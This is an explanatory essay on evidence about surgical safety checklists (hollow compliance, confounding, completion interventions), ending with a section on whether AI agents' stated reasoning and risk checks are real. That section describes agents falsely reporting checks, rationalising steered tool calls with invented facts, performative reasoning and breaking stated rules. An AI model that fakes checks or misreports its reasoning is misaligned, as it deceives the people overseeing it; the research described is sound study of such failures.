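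More than a third of the hospitals adopted the checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began, and some of those may well have been doing the minimum. Urbach and colleagues reasoned that if reluctance was the problem, earlier adopters should have benefited more because they were more enthusiastic, but found no such difference. This is modest evidence against Leape's explanation, because the adoption date is only a rough guide to enthusiasm. Almost all the hospitals (97 of 101) had also used some special intervention or educational programme to support the checklist, although the province did not require formal team training.

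Leape also thought three months was too short to see an effect. The pilot study is evidence against this, because it found an effect even though it began collecting its "after" data in the first week of checklist use. The children's study had a later and longer follow-up period and still found no effect. However, its "before" year began in October 2008, and some Ontario hospitals had adopted the checklist as early as that June. Any children those hospitals treated with the checklist during the "before" year would have made the two periods look more alike.

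O'Leary and colleagues suggest instead that there may be a ceiling effect, in which patients at low risk have little room to improve. This is convincing for healthy children having their appendix or tonsils out, but less so for adults having emergency surgery in Ontario, whose risk of death was 4.51% before the checklist and 4.12% afterwards. That difference was also not significant.

In a commentary published by Longwoods, clinicians who had helped to introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the study's methods and worried that publishing it would do patients a disservice. They knew the programme well, but they also had a stake in its success.

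Hollow compliance probably explains some of Ontario's result, but it is too convenient as a full explanation. If researchers attribute every failure to staff not really using the checklist and every success to staff using it, no result could count against the checklist. They therefore need to measure use separately from outcomes, preferably without relying on ticked boxes.

### Completed and incomplete lists

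Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) used the records of 25,513 adults at a Dutch university hospital to compare patients by how much of the checklist their team completed. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds ratio for death was 0.44 for patients with a fully completed checklist, 1.09 for those with a partly completed one, and 1.16 for those with none.

Completing the checklist appears to more than halve the risk of death, but the effect of partly completing it is unclear. The confidence intervals for partial and missing lists, 0.78 to 1.52 and 0.86 to 1.56, are compatible with some benefit, no effect or real harm. The study therefore does not show that an incomplete checklist is worse than no checklist.

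For all patients treated after the hospital introduced the checklist, whether or not anyone completed it, the odds ratio was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98). This figure is more trustworthy because the choice of which patients get a completed checklist cannot distort it. It is also close to Ontario's 0.91. Only the 0.85 is statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

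In fact, a mixture of the three groups gives almost exactly the overall result. Urbach and colleagues report that teams at this hospital fully completed 39% of checklists. If the odds ratio was 0.44 for those patients and about 1.12 for the rest, and the groups would otherwise have had similar risks, the average is:

0.39 × 0.44 + 0.61 × 1.12 ≈ 0.85

This pattern would appear if the checklist helped patients only when teams completed it. It would also appear if the checklist helped all patients modestly and teams tended to complete it for those who were going to do well anyway.

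In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues (2016) studied complications in 6,714 patients at five hospitals in the English health service. A researcher at each site recorded whether the team had completed each of the checklist's three parts. Teams completed all three in 62.1% of operations and at least one in 96.7%. Complications affected 9.7% of patients whose teams completed every part and 16.9% of those whose teams completed none.

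The researchers adjusted for the patient's condition and the severity of the operation using POSSUM, a standard surgical risk score. After adjustment, the odds ratio for complications was 0.57 when all three parts were completed (confidence interval 0.37 to 0.87). They found no association with deaths, but there were too few deaths to draw a firm conclusion. The group with no parts completed was also small, about 220 patients, so the comparison depends on fewer than 40 people with complications.

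Much of the apparent benefit came with the sign-out. Patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had a complication rate about four percentage points lower than those whose teams completed only two parts, usually the sign-in and time-out. That gap seems large, because a sign-out can catch a missing sponge or prompt a better plan for recovery but cannot prevent bleeding that happened an hour earlier. It may partly reflect other differences between teams that still do a sign-out when everybody wants to leave and teams that skip it.

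### Sicker patients and disorganised teams

This problem is called confounding. A third factor makes both an incomplete checklist and a bad outcome more likely, so the two appear together even if neither causes the other. The invented figures below show how strong the effect can be. They assume that the checklist does nothing, that the risk of death is 1% in routine surgery and 10% in emergencies, and that teams complete the checklist in 80% of routine operations but 20% of emergencies.

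| | Completed list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | 7,200, with 72 deaths (1%) | 1,800, with 18 deaths (1%) |
| Emergencies | 200, with 20 deaths (10%) | 800, with 80 deaths (10%) |
| All operations | 7,400, with 92 deaths (1.2%) | 2,600, with 98 deaths (3.8%) |

Patients with a completed checklist die at about a third of the rate of the others, although the checklist made no difference to anyone's outcome. Comparing emergencies only with other emergencies removes this apparent benefit. Statistical adjustment does this for several factors at once, but only for recorded factors.

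Urbach and colleagues quote odds ratios from the Dutch data of 0.23 for a completed list and 1.57 for no list, which seem to be the figures before adjustment. Adjusting for patients' characteristics, other illnesses and surgical specialty brought them to 0.44 and 1.16, so a good part of the original difference came from the patients. A better record of how ill each patient was might have reduced the difference further, though nobody can say by how much.

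The reasons staff give for incomplete lists also suggest confounding. In *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, 62 of 5,145 checklists were incomplete. In 26 of those cases a team member, usually the surgeon, was absent, and in another 17 the patient was unstable. Unstable patients are more likely to die with or without a checklist. A patient's collapse may even cause the incomplete checklist, because a team rushing the patient to intensive care has no time for a sign-out.

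Confounding can also make the checklist look less effective than it is. Singer, Berry and colleagues, in *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that teams in South Carolina completed procedural items more often in complex cases, and communication items more often in cases that involved stress. If teams take more care when they expect trouble, completed checklists will be more common in riskier operations, and a study that doesn't account for this will underestimate the benefit.

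The same researchers found that better checklist performance was associated with better teamwork and more commitment from surgeons. A well-organised team may give antibiotics on time, notice bleeding early and complete the checklist. This kind of confounding is harder to remove because patients' notes contain little about how well people work together. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that a completed checklist may partly reflect attitudes the team already had.

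Some associations between checklist use and lower mortality are too strong to be plausible as effects of the checklist. In *Magnitude of post-operative mortality and associated factors among patients who underwent surgery*, a study at one Ethiopian hospital, patients with a checklist had 82% lower odds of death, a larger reduction than a single page of questions is likely to cause. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, a wider survey of Ethiopian hospitals and clinics, found lower mortality where staff used the checklist but no significant difference in wound infections. Infections are among the outcomes the checklist should affect most directly, because it includes a question about antibiotics, but the survey's figures don't rule out a real reduction in infections.

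### False ticks in outcome studies

Most studies of completion and outcomes take their completion figures from the hospital's own records. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the files of 103 gynaecological patients in Vienna. They found a checklist in 93% of the files, but only 22% of the lists had every item ticked. Neither completeness nor complications differed significantly between day and night shifts, but with only 17 complications in total, the study could have missed quite a large difference. The researchers thought it "highly unlikely" that staff had ticked checks they had not done, but the video comparisons from Copenhagen make that assumption hard to accept.

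False ticks can bias the results in either direction. If they are scattered at random, they mix patients who were properly checked with patients who were not, so a real benefit looks smaller than it is. If staff fill in the checklist afterwards when all has gone well but leave it blank in a crisis, completed checklists will look protective even if they do nothing.

Video avoids this problem. In *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024) used the OR Black Box to relate teams' performance of the checklist to their patients' outcomes. This is the right measure of use, but it does not remove confounding, since a team that performs the checklist well on camera may also be better at everything else. Grantcharov, who developed the recorder, was again one of the researchers.

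Researchers can separate the checklist's effect from the team's only by changing how teams use the checklist and then measuring outcomes. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* summarises a project that did this at two academic hospitals. Teams used the redesigned list more faithfully, and an exploratory analysis suggested fewer serious complications. Because this result is exploratory and comes from only two hospitals, it supports running a larger trial but little beyond that.

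### When more checking did not save lives

The largest trial of this kind, BetterBirth, tested a checklist for childbirth instead of surgery. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*, randomly assigned 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh to receive eight months of coaching in the WHO checklist or to continue as usual. Independent observers watched a sample of births to check whether staff followed recommended practices, such as washing their hands.

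After two months, birth attendants in the coached facilities carried out 73% of these practices, compared with 42% in the other facilities. After 12 months, when the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. Yet in 15.1% of births at the coached facilities and 15.3% at the others, the mother or baby died or the mother had a severe complication within a week. The trial included more than 157,000 births, and the confidence interval ranged from a 17% reduction in risk to an 18% increase.

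Hollow compliance cannot fully explain this result, because the observers saw staff doing more of what the list required. Even when adherence was highest, attendants still omitted more than a quarter of the practices, and those may have been the most important ones. The facilities may also have lacked the skills, equipment or emergency transport that the women in most danger needed. For example, a midwife who was reminded by the checklist to look for heavy bleeding may have had no blood for a transfusion.

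Childbirth in Uttar Pradesh is very different from planned surgery in Copenhagen, so the trial does not show that surgical checklists are useless. But it is a reason not to assume that more checking will save lives, even when staff actually do the checks.

### How strong the case for harm is

There is fairly good evidence that introducing a checklist with training and local support reduces complications after surgery. The Norwegian trial is the strongest evidence for this, and the pilot study also supports it. The evidence for fewer deaths is weaker, because the trial did not establish a reduction and the larger reductions come from studies without random assignment. Requiring the checklist seems to achieve little by itself, though Ontario's figures don't rule out a small benefit.

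The claim that incomplete checklists harm patients is less certain. In several studies, patients with incomplete checklists do worse, and the missed checks may well cause some of the difference. For instance, if a checklist helps by ensuring patients get antibiotics on time, patients whose teams skip that question and forget the drug will have more infections. But no trial has randomly assigned surgical teams to complete or omit parts of the list, and the available comparisons cannot separate the effect of a missed check from that of a patient's poor health or a disorganised team.

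Mayer and colleagues estimated that completing all three parts of the checklist for every patient would reduce complications by 14%, with a range of 7% to 21%. This estimate assumes that the checklist caused the entire difference between their groups, which they consider unlikely. The true benefit is probably smaller and would vary between hospitals, because an extra spoken item helps more where staff often forget the care it refers to.

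These totals are also almost no help in measuring the errors that identity and site checks are meant to prevent. Neither the pilot study nor the Ontario study counted operations on the wrong side or the wrong patient as a separate complication. Such operations are rare, so a hospital could prevent all of them without visibly changing its complication rate. For these errors, the best evidence of harm still comes from individual cases, such as that of the woman whose surgeon removed the wrong lesion.

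## Interventions that raised observed completion

Several hospitals have gotten surgical teams to carry out much more of the checklist, as observers in the room confirmed. The hospitals changed how the list looked, who ran it, who took part, what feedback staff received on their performance, or what staff could do before finishing it. Most made several of these changes at once. It is much less certain that the teams also got better at catching mistakes, because the projects mainly counted what teams said, and none tested them with planted errors the way the Mainz surgeons had.

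### Sheets, screens and whiteboards

In Adelaide, where observers had measured compliance at 3.5%, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one. They also ran an education and marketing campaign, coached staff and adjusted the process in response to comments. They audited the operating rooms in person five times over four rounds of changes, and compliance rose to 63%. In surveys, staff said the new list fitted easily into their work.

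A reusable sheet cannot go into a patient's notes, so only the people in the room read it. That may have encouraged teams to read it aloud instead of treating it as a form to fill in. But the coaching and the campaign came at the same time, so the audits cannot show how much each contributed.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. If both figures are shares of checklists with no missing items, then 63% of checklists would correspond to about 98% of items completed, under the same assumptions by which 3.5% corresponded to about 84%.

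*Aviation-Style Computerized Surgical Safety Checklist Displayed on a Large Screen* (2020) describes a hospital that moved its checklist from a wall poster to a large central screen, operated by the person giving the anaesthetic. Observers found that teams completed every item in the pre-anaesthesia part of the list in 2.1% of 671 cases before the change and 86.3% of 547 cases after it. Counting only fully completed lists does not explain the increase, because teams had done less than three-quarters of the items in 73% of the earlier cases but in only three of the later ones.

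The researchers used segmented regression, which fits one trend before a change and another after it, then tests for a jump between them. This guards against mistaking a gradual improvement for an effect of the screen. It cannot separate the screen's effect from the effect of anything else that changed on the same day, such as who ran the list.

Cheaper displays may help too. Levy, Wilt and Lantz (2023), in *Standardization and visualization of the surgical time-out*, report that teams completed significantly more items after their hospital put the time-out on a whiteboard. MDedge's *White board in the OR adds a layer of safety* describes a conference study in which a whiteboard helped the team remember what they had heard at the time-out. Remembering the information is closer to the checklist's purpose than completing the items, because a surgeon who remembers an allergy can act on it an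 hour later, but it doesn't protect the patient if the team was told the wrong side.

### A named leader and a local list

Checklist completion at the children's hospital that Rogers and colleagues studied rose from 30% to 96% in two years. ECRI describes these figures as percentages of operations, but the 30% was a percentage of checkpoints, so the 96% probably is too. The hospital had originally expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. It then asked staff to help revise the checklist, defined what each item required, and put the circulating nurse in charge. A council of surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and managers oversaw the change.

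The hospital chose a nurse because a surgeon in charge might reinforce the hierarchy and discourage others from speaking up. The hospital with the large screen put the anaesthesia staff in charge, and completion also rose greatly there. Naming one person may therefore matter more than that person's profession, although neither project tested this separately.

A hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, took a similar approach at no extra cost. According to *Quality improvement strategy to enhance compliance*, the hospital adapted the checklist, discussed the scientific evidence with surgeons, and trained nurses and gave them more authority to use it. Compliance with the time-out started at 26% and then varied between 60% and 90% over 26 months of monitoring, so the improvement outlasted the launch.

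*Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) reports even better results from a new checklist in Gloucestershire, England. Compliance was 91% at sign-in and 94% at time-out in the first audit, and rose to 99% and 100% in the second, in December 2018. Auditors recorded the whole team as engaged every time in both audits. In the Copenhagen videos, an average of 77% of people were focused at time-out, so the Gloucestershire auditors may have used an easier standard.

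### Parents at the first check

Hospitals can also involve parents, who already know the answers to some checklist items. Anderson, Tsao and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observed 484 checks before children had anaesthetics for planned operations. Staff completed the full checklist in only 41% of cases. Of the six items that a parent could help with (identity, procedure, site mark, weight, allergies and fasting), staff covered a median of five when parents were present and two when they were absent.

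A parent's answer can be an independent check because the parent knows, for example, which side their son's hernia is on without reading the consent form. In *Parental Involvement in the Preoperative Surgical Safety Checklist Is Welcomed*, a survey of 42 parents, one was concerned because the surgical team had changed the procedure on the form. The change was correct, but the parent had noticed that the form no longer matched what they expected, which is the kind of discrepancy the check should reveal.

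Parents' presence may not explain the difference between five items and two, because parents might have been absent when staff were busier or the child's situation was unusual. Staff confirmed individual items in 28% to 78% of checks with engaged parents, compared with 1% to 9% when parents were not engaged. These figures are even harder to interpret, because observers judged engagement partly by whether parents understood the items, and parents could hardly show that they understood items staff had skipped. Even if parents do improve the first check, they are not normally in the operating room for the time-out.

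### Feedback from colleagues and cameras

Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022), in *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, report on eleven Swiss hospitals where staff observed one another's checks. The 74 observers had a day's training. They gave teams brief feedback straight after a check by describing what had happened, giving an opinion on it and asking an open question. Over five months the hospitals documented 715 observations. Observers gave feedback after 79% of them, and teams reacted mainly positively to about two-thirds of the feedback.

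The study's aim was to find out whether hospitals could run such a scheme. It did not compare completion before and after the feedback, so it provides no evidence that the feedback raised it. Its main value here is its stricter scoring. For each item, observers noted whether the coordinator read it out, whether someone compared it with another source such as the patient's wristband, and whether a second person confirmed it aloud.

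| Item | Read out | Compared with another source | Confirmed by a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient identity, sign-in | 98% | 76% | 92% |
| Allergies, sign-in | 72% | 61% | 64% |
| Patient identity, time-out | 97% | 45% | 83% |
| Procedure, time-out | 98% | 31% | 84% |
| Surgical site, time-out | 84% | 32% | 71% |
| Procedure, sign-out | 60% | 17% | 42% |

Teams confirmed the procedure aloud in 98% of time-outs, but in more than two-thirds of time-outs the observer saw nobody compare it with anything else. Counting only spoken items would hide this gap. Each hospital set its own rules for what counted as a visual check, so the middle column mixes different standards. The hospitals had volunteered and their staff were scoring colleagues, which probably made the results look better than usual.

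Observing checks is also tiring. After a trial run, Fridrich and colleagues advised against doing more than five observations in a row. Most observers did not answer the later survey about the programme. Of the 27 who did, 63% said their hospital would continue the observations.

Hospitals can also use cameras instead of human observers. *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite* (Overdyk, Dowling and Newman, 2016) describes a hospital that filmed its operating rooms and randomly chose which ones would also receive feedback. The paper reports improvements in both safety and efficiency. Random assignment makes the design stronger than most in this field, and because the hospital filmed every room, the comparison tests the effect of feedback rather than of being on camera.

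The feedback appeared on large screens in the corridors, which showed each room's status and how efficiently its team was working. Staff may have felt pressure to be quick as well as careful. They had also all received fresh training on the checklist just before the experiment, so feedback could affect staff without that training differently.

### Blocking the next step

A forcing function blocks the next step until staff have completed or recorded a required one. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville introduced an electronic time-out with this feature in 2010. The questions appear on a 40-inch screen, and a nurse ticks each one as the team answers. Patient Safety Solutions' *Vanderbilt’s Electronic Procedural Timeout* (2016) reports that staff cannot continue documenting the case until every item is ticked, and that compliance is essentially 100%.

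That figure means little by itself because the software accepts only a completed checklist. A nurse who needs to get on with the record must tick an item even if the anaesthetist has ignored it, and cannot leave it blank to show that it was skipped. The software also blocks only the record, so a surgeon could make the incision while the nurse is still at the computer.

Vanderbilt has better evidence, because three medical students secretly observed 80 operations one month before the system started, 80 one month after and 80 at nine months. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Electronic checklist helps enhance surgical safety*, teams covered 50% of the core time-out items before, 82% at one month and 86% at nine. Confirmation of the patient's identity rose from 51% to 99%, and of the site and side from 60% to 94%. Teams' practice in the operating room therefore improved along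 with the record. The study had no comparison group, but teams were unlikely to be performing for observers they didn't know about.

The habit seems to have lasted. Freundlich, Bulka and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, observed 166 planned operations at Vanderbilt in December 2016, again without telling the teams why. Every team held a time-out. Somebody named the procedure in 99% of them, the antibiotics in 99% and the allergies in 94%. The average time-out took 61 seconds, or just under five seconds for each of the 13 questions on the standard list. Often at least one person was distracted.

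Teams stopped ten of those 166 time-outs because of a safety concern. This is the closest thing in the Vanderbilt studies to evidence that the check caught problems. However, nobody had counted such stops before 2010, and some of the concerns may have been groundless.

The hospital had too few wrong operations to establish whether the system reduced them. It had two in 253,838 operations over the six years before the system, and none in 243,939 over the five years after. If the system had made no difference, there would have been about a 26% chance that both errors fell in the earlier period. The system's developers calculated an 84% probability that the true rate had fallen, but acknowledged substantial uncertainty.

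Another hospital applied the same principle to the needles anaesthetists use to numb a limb before surgery. Anaesthetists occasionally inject the wrong side. The hospital already required a time-out, but in 2007 it gave the nurse sole control of the needles. She handed them over only when the time-out was finished, then stayed at the bedside until the injection began. *Fewer Wrong-Site Peripheral Nerve Blocks Following Updates to Anesthesia Time-Out Policy* compared 2003–2006 with 2007–2016 and found a reduction in wrong-side injections.

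This is the most direct evidence of the group, because the researchers counted the error the check was meant to prevent. The policy also blocked the dangerous act until the time-out was done, and left little time for anyone to forget what the team had confirmed. But much else in anaesthesia could have changed over the 14 years, and a nurse can still hand over the needle after a careless time-out. Patient Safety Solutions suggests a surgical version, in which nobody opens the instrument trays until the team has finished the list.

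### Shorter lists

Hospitals could also raise completion by removing questions. For emergencies, Vanderbilt uses a time-out with three questions instead of the usual 13. This is sensible when a case is urgent, but comparing the two versions would not show the effect of shortening the list, because emergency teams work under different conditions.

A rise in completion after a hospital shortens its list is also hard to interpret, like a better response rate after it retires useless alerts. The Copenhagen time-out had eight items, of which teams completed 47% on average, and two of the eight went unmentioned in every operation. Deleting those two would raise completion without anyone saying another word:

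47% × 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 63%

Hospitals that revise their lists locally may owe some of their improvement to deleting items. Deletion can hardly explain most of the children's hospital's rise from 30% to 96%, because the hospital would have had to delete more than two-thirds of its list to achieve that rise by deletion alone.

To learn whether removing checklist items improves attention, a hospital would need to track the items it kept. It would also need to watch for errors that the deleted items used to catch.

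### Whether the gains last

Checklist use can decline after a strong start. *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Sendlhofer, Mosbacher and colleagues, 2015) describes three unannounced audits at the Graz hospital after it introduced the list. Teams used the checklist in 95% of operations at the first audit and 90% at the third. Over the same period, the completion rate for the lists they used fell from 82% to 53%. In a staff survey, 91% said they used the checklist regularly, which was probably true, but managers could not have detected the fall in completion from that answer.

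Many audits end too soon to detect a later decline in completion. For *Ensuring Safe Surgery*, auditors at a hospital in Karachi observed 60 operations, presented the results to staff, and observed another 60, all within three months. Even a large improvement over that period might have occurred because staff had just heard that auditors were watching.

Other projects change both the practice and how they measure it. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit in Sudan, took its baseline from the records of 101 past operations, then followed 203 new ones as they happened. Between the two stages, the hospital also standardised its checklist paperwork. Any improvement could therefore be partly due to better record-keeping, even if teams talked no more than before.

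Nearly all these studies compare a single hospital before and after the intervention. Hospitals tend to start such projects when their results are unusually bad, and results would often improve somewhat anyway. Such chance improvement could explain some of the smaller gains, but not plausibly a rise from 2% to 86%. Selective publication is probably a bigger problem, because a hospital whose campaign failed has little reason to write about it.

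Comparison groups help, provided the researchers measure the right thing. *Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training* used one and found almost no change in how often teams attempted a time-out but a large change in its quality, which a count of attempts would have missed. Teams in both groups still held a sign-out in only 16 of the 96 operations. *Improving Patient Safety Culture Perceptions in Resource‐Limited Operating Rooms*, a Tunisian study, also had a comparison hospital and followed staff for 21 months, but it measured their opinions of the safety culture rather than what they did during checks.

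*Evaluation of a patient safety programme on Surgical Safety Checklist Compliance* (2018) measured both checklist use and recorded clinical incidents. After the programme, observers saw teams carry out the sign-out in 94.5% of operations, up from 79.3%. Recorded incidents also rose, from 0.13% to 0.25%. Doing the sign-out more often is unlikely to have made surgery more dangerous, but the programme may have made staff more willing to report problems. If so, the count of reported incidents cannot show whether staff also prevented more of them.

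## Whether an AI agent's stated reasoning and checks are real

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, and developers often make the agent write out its reasoning before it takes them. That written reasoning may have no effect on what the agent does, just as a surgical team may recite a time-out without checking anything.

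There are three main ways to make an agent reason first. A developer can put an instruction in the prompt, such as "assess the risks before you delete anything". The developer can also build the requirement into a tool, so that the delete command does not run until the agent fills in a risk field. Or the company that makes the model can train it to write reasoning before every answer, as with reasoning models.

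Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free space on a server, and the prompt requires a risk check before any deletion. The agent writes that it has listed the contents of an old directory, that the software can regenerate every file in it, and that a backup exists. It concludes that deletion is safe and deletes the directory.

This risk check could be hollow because the reasoning was unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect what determined the action. The request alone may have led the model to choose deletion, in which case it would have written something reassuring whatever was in the directory. Or the check could be hollow because the agent never listed the directory's contents or looked for a backup, and falsely reported that it had.

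An agent can invent facts, and its stated reasoning can fail to determine its action, but either problem can occur without the other. An agent can run every check and ignore the results. It can also invent a backup and delete the directory because of it, in which case the reasoning did determine the action and the harm came from the false fact. A log of the agent's commands is enough to reveal that the backup was invented, but researchers have to experiment on the model to learn what determined its action.

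### Predicting the action before the reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to these activations to predict something about the language model's behaviour.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, based only on its activations from just before it began to reason. They studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Each request came with a list of tools, and sometimes none of them suited the request.

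The researchers scored the probes by how often they ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. In more than 80% of cases, the early prediction matched the one made at the end of the reasoning.

A good early prediction doesn't prove that the model had already decided. If somebody asks about the weather and the only tool is a weather service, anyone who reads the request can predict the call. So the researchers also tried steering, in which they change the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. They averaged the activations for cases with a tool call, subtracted the average for cases without one, and added a multiple of the difference:

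steered activations = original activations + α × (average with tool call − average without)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues' summary is that steering changed the model's action in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the requests. Their table shows 11% to 79% at the strongest settings. Steering with a direction from an unrelated task changed no actions, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model.

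The model's reasoning often changed to fit the steering. In one case, the request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B correctly wrote that it could not play music. When steered toward calling a tool, it noted the same mismatch but still reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified such changes. On one set of requests, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they judged that the model had invented facts or wishes to justify the call. When steering stopped a call, the model rarely invented anything and mostly hedged at greater length or wavered.

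These results show that the stated reasoning can be a rationalisation, but not how often it is one when nobody is steering the model. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so they did not isolate the effect of its state beforehand. Steering towards a tool call changed Qwen3-4B's action more often with reasoning switched on (62% of cases on one set) than with it off (29%). Either the steering changed the reasoning, which then influenced the action, or writing more tokens gave the steering more chances to work.

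### Easy questions and hard ones

In many tool-calling requests, the right choice is obvious. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easier and harder questions using much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier multiple-choice questions mostly tested recall, while the harder ones required graduate-level science and several steps of reasoning.

The researchers estimated the model's eventual answer at successive points in its reasoning in three ways: they used a probe, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and asked another AI model to judge from the text alone whether the first had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model is writing as if it were still undecided, which the researchers call performative reasoning.

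On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed a choice. On the harder ones, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's, where zero means they improved at the same rate. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been for show.

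One easy question was about the term "New World Order". The probe gave more than 90% confidence in one answer from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured an answer that was right for version 2, but its prediction changed when the text turned to the differences in version 3.

Changes of mind in the text also seem to reflect changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues counted points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. These appeared in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. But the researchers found that the text and the probe changed in no consistent order, so a written "wait" doesn't show when the change inside the model happened.

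Larger models also reached their answers earlier on the same questions. If this holds for agents, more tasks will be easy for improved models, and they will write more of their required reasoning after settling on an answer. This is a guess, because the experiments used exam questions rather than actions. A model can also change its early answer, as the Python question shows.

### When the action follows the text

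Whether an agent can safely delete a directory may depend on events several steps earlier. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small task of this kind, in which an agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching any locked file. Every so often, a background job switched the lock on one file and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could work out which files were locked only by combining the opening list with every later event.

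The tests used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

One explanation is that the model needs to write down intermediate results to continue the calculation. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of dependent calculations may not fit into the work the model does before its first word. But when the researchers varied the text just before the command in 400 saved situations per model, extra tokens alone did not help.

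| Text before the command | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3-8B | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is clear for both models.

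The researchers then tested whether the action depended on the content of the reasoning. They made pairs of situations that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and swapped the two texts. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it kept its original reasoning, but it did in 43 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version. Changing the situation while keeping the text the same made a difference in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in none of 104 pairs with its original reasoning and in 41 with the swapped reasoning.

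In a harder version, the lock had changed once since the opening list. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped text, and its moves of the locked file rose from four to 39 in 122 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B's moves of the locked file rose only from seven to 12 in 303 pairs. Reasoning did help Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 98 pairs when it didn't reason. But it moved the unlocked file, which it was supposed to archive, about as rarely with reasoning as without. Reasoning may have made it more cautious about moving files in general.

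These results and those of the steering experiments can both be true, because an early leaning could shape the text, and the text could then determine the action. The written reasoning would then be a real cause of the deletion, even though the decision began earlier. Somebody monitoring the agent could still use the text to anticipate a bad deletion. But a developer who wants the risk check to change the agent's mind also needs the agent to be able to reach a conclusion it was not already leaning towards.

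The tasks also differ in difficulty, since choosing whether to call a weather service takes little calculation, while tracking locks takes several steps. Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference between recall and multi-step questions, but none of these studies directly varied the difficulty of an agent's actions.

### From the reasoning to the conclusion

An agent can also reason badly and then act faithfully on its conclusion. Wang (2026) separated reasoning from acting in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* by having language models play poker. In the simplest version, the agents reasoned freely but had to state their decision on a separate line before acting. The action differed from the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

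When Wang instead used software to extract the decision from the free-flowing text, the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The software often extracted the wrong decision because players mention several options before choosing one. Mismatch rates measured this way may mostly reflect extraction errors rather than unfaithful reasoning.

In a second experiment, agents had to estimate their chance of winning and the pot odds, which are the price of staying in as a share of the resulting pot:

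pot odds = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call)

They also had to restate the rule that they should fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku decided to call because it thought the hand was marginal.

Haiku broke its own restated rule like this in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3%. In all but one of its 218 cases, Haiku played more passively than the rule required. Prompting Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

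The close match between decision and action is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the stated decision caused the action, since both could come from the same earlier leaning. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps are better evidence of cause because changing the text changed the action. Wang's results show that a reviewer should check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. An agent might correctly note that a directory contains a file from yesterday, restate a rule against deleting recent work, and still delete the file because it looks unimportant. The poker errors tended to be cautious, but errors about deletion might not be.

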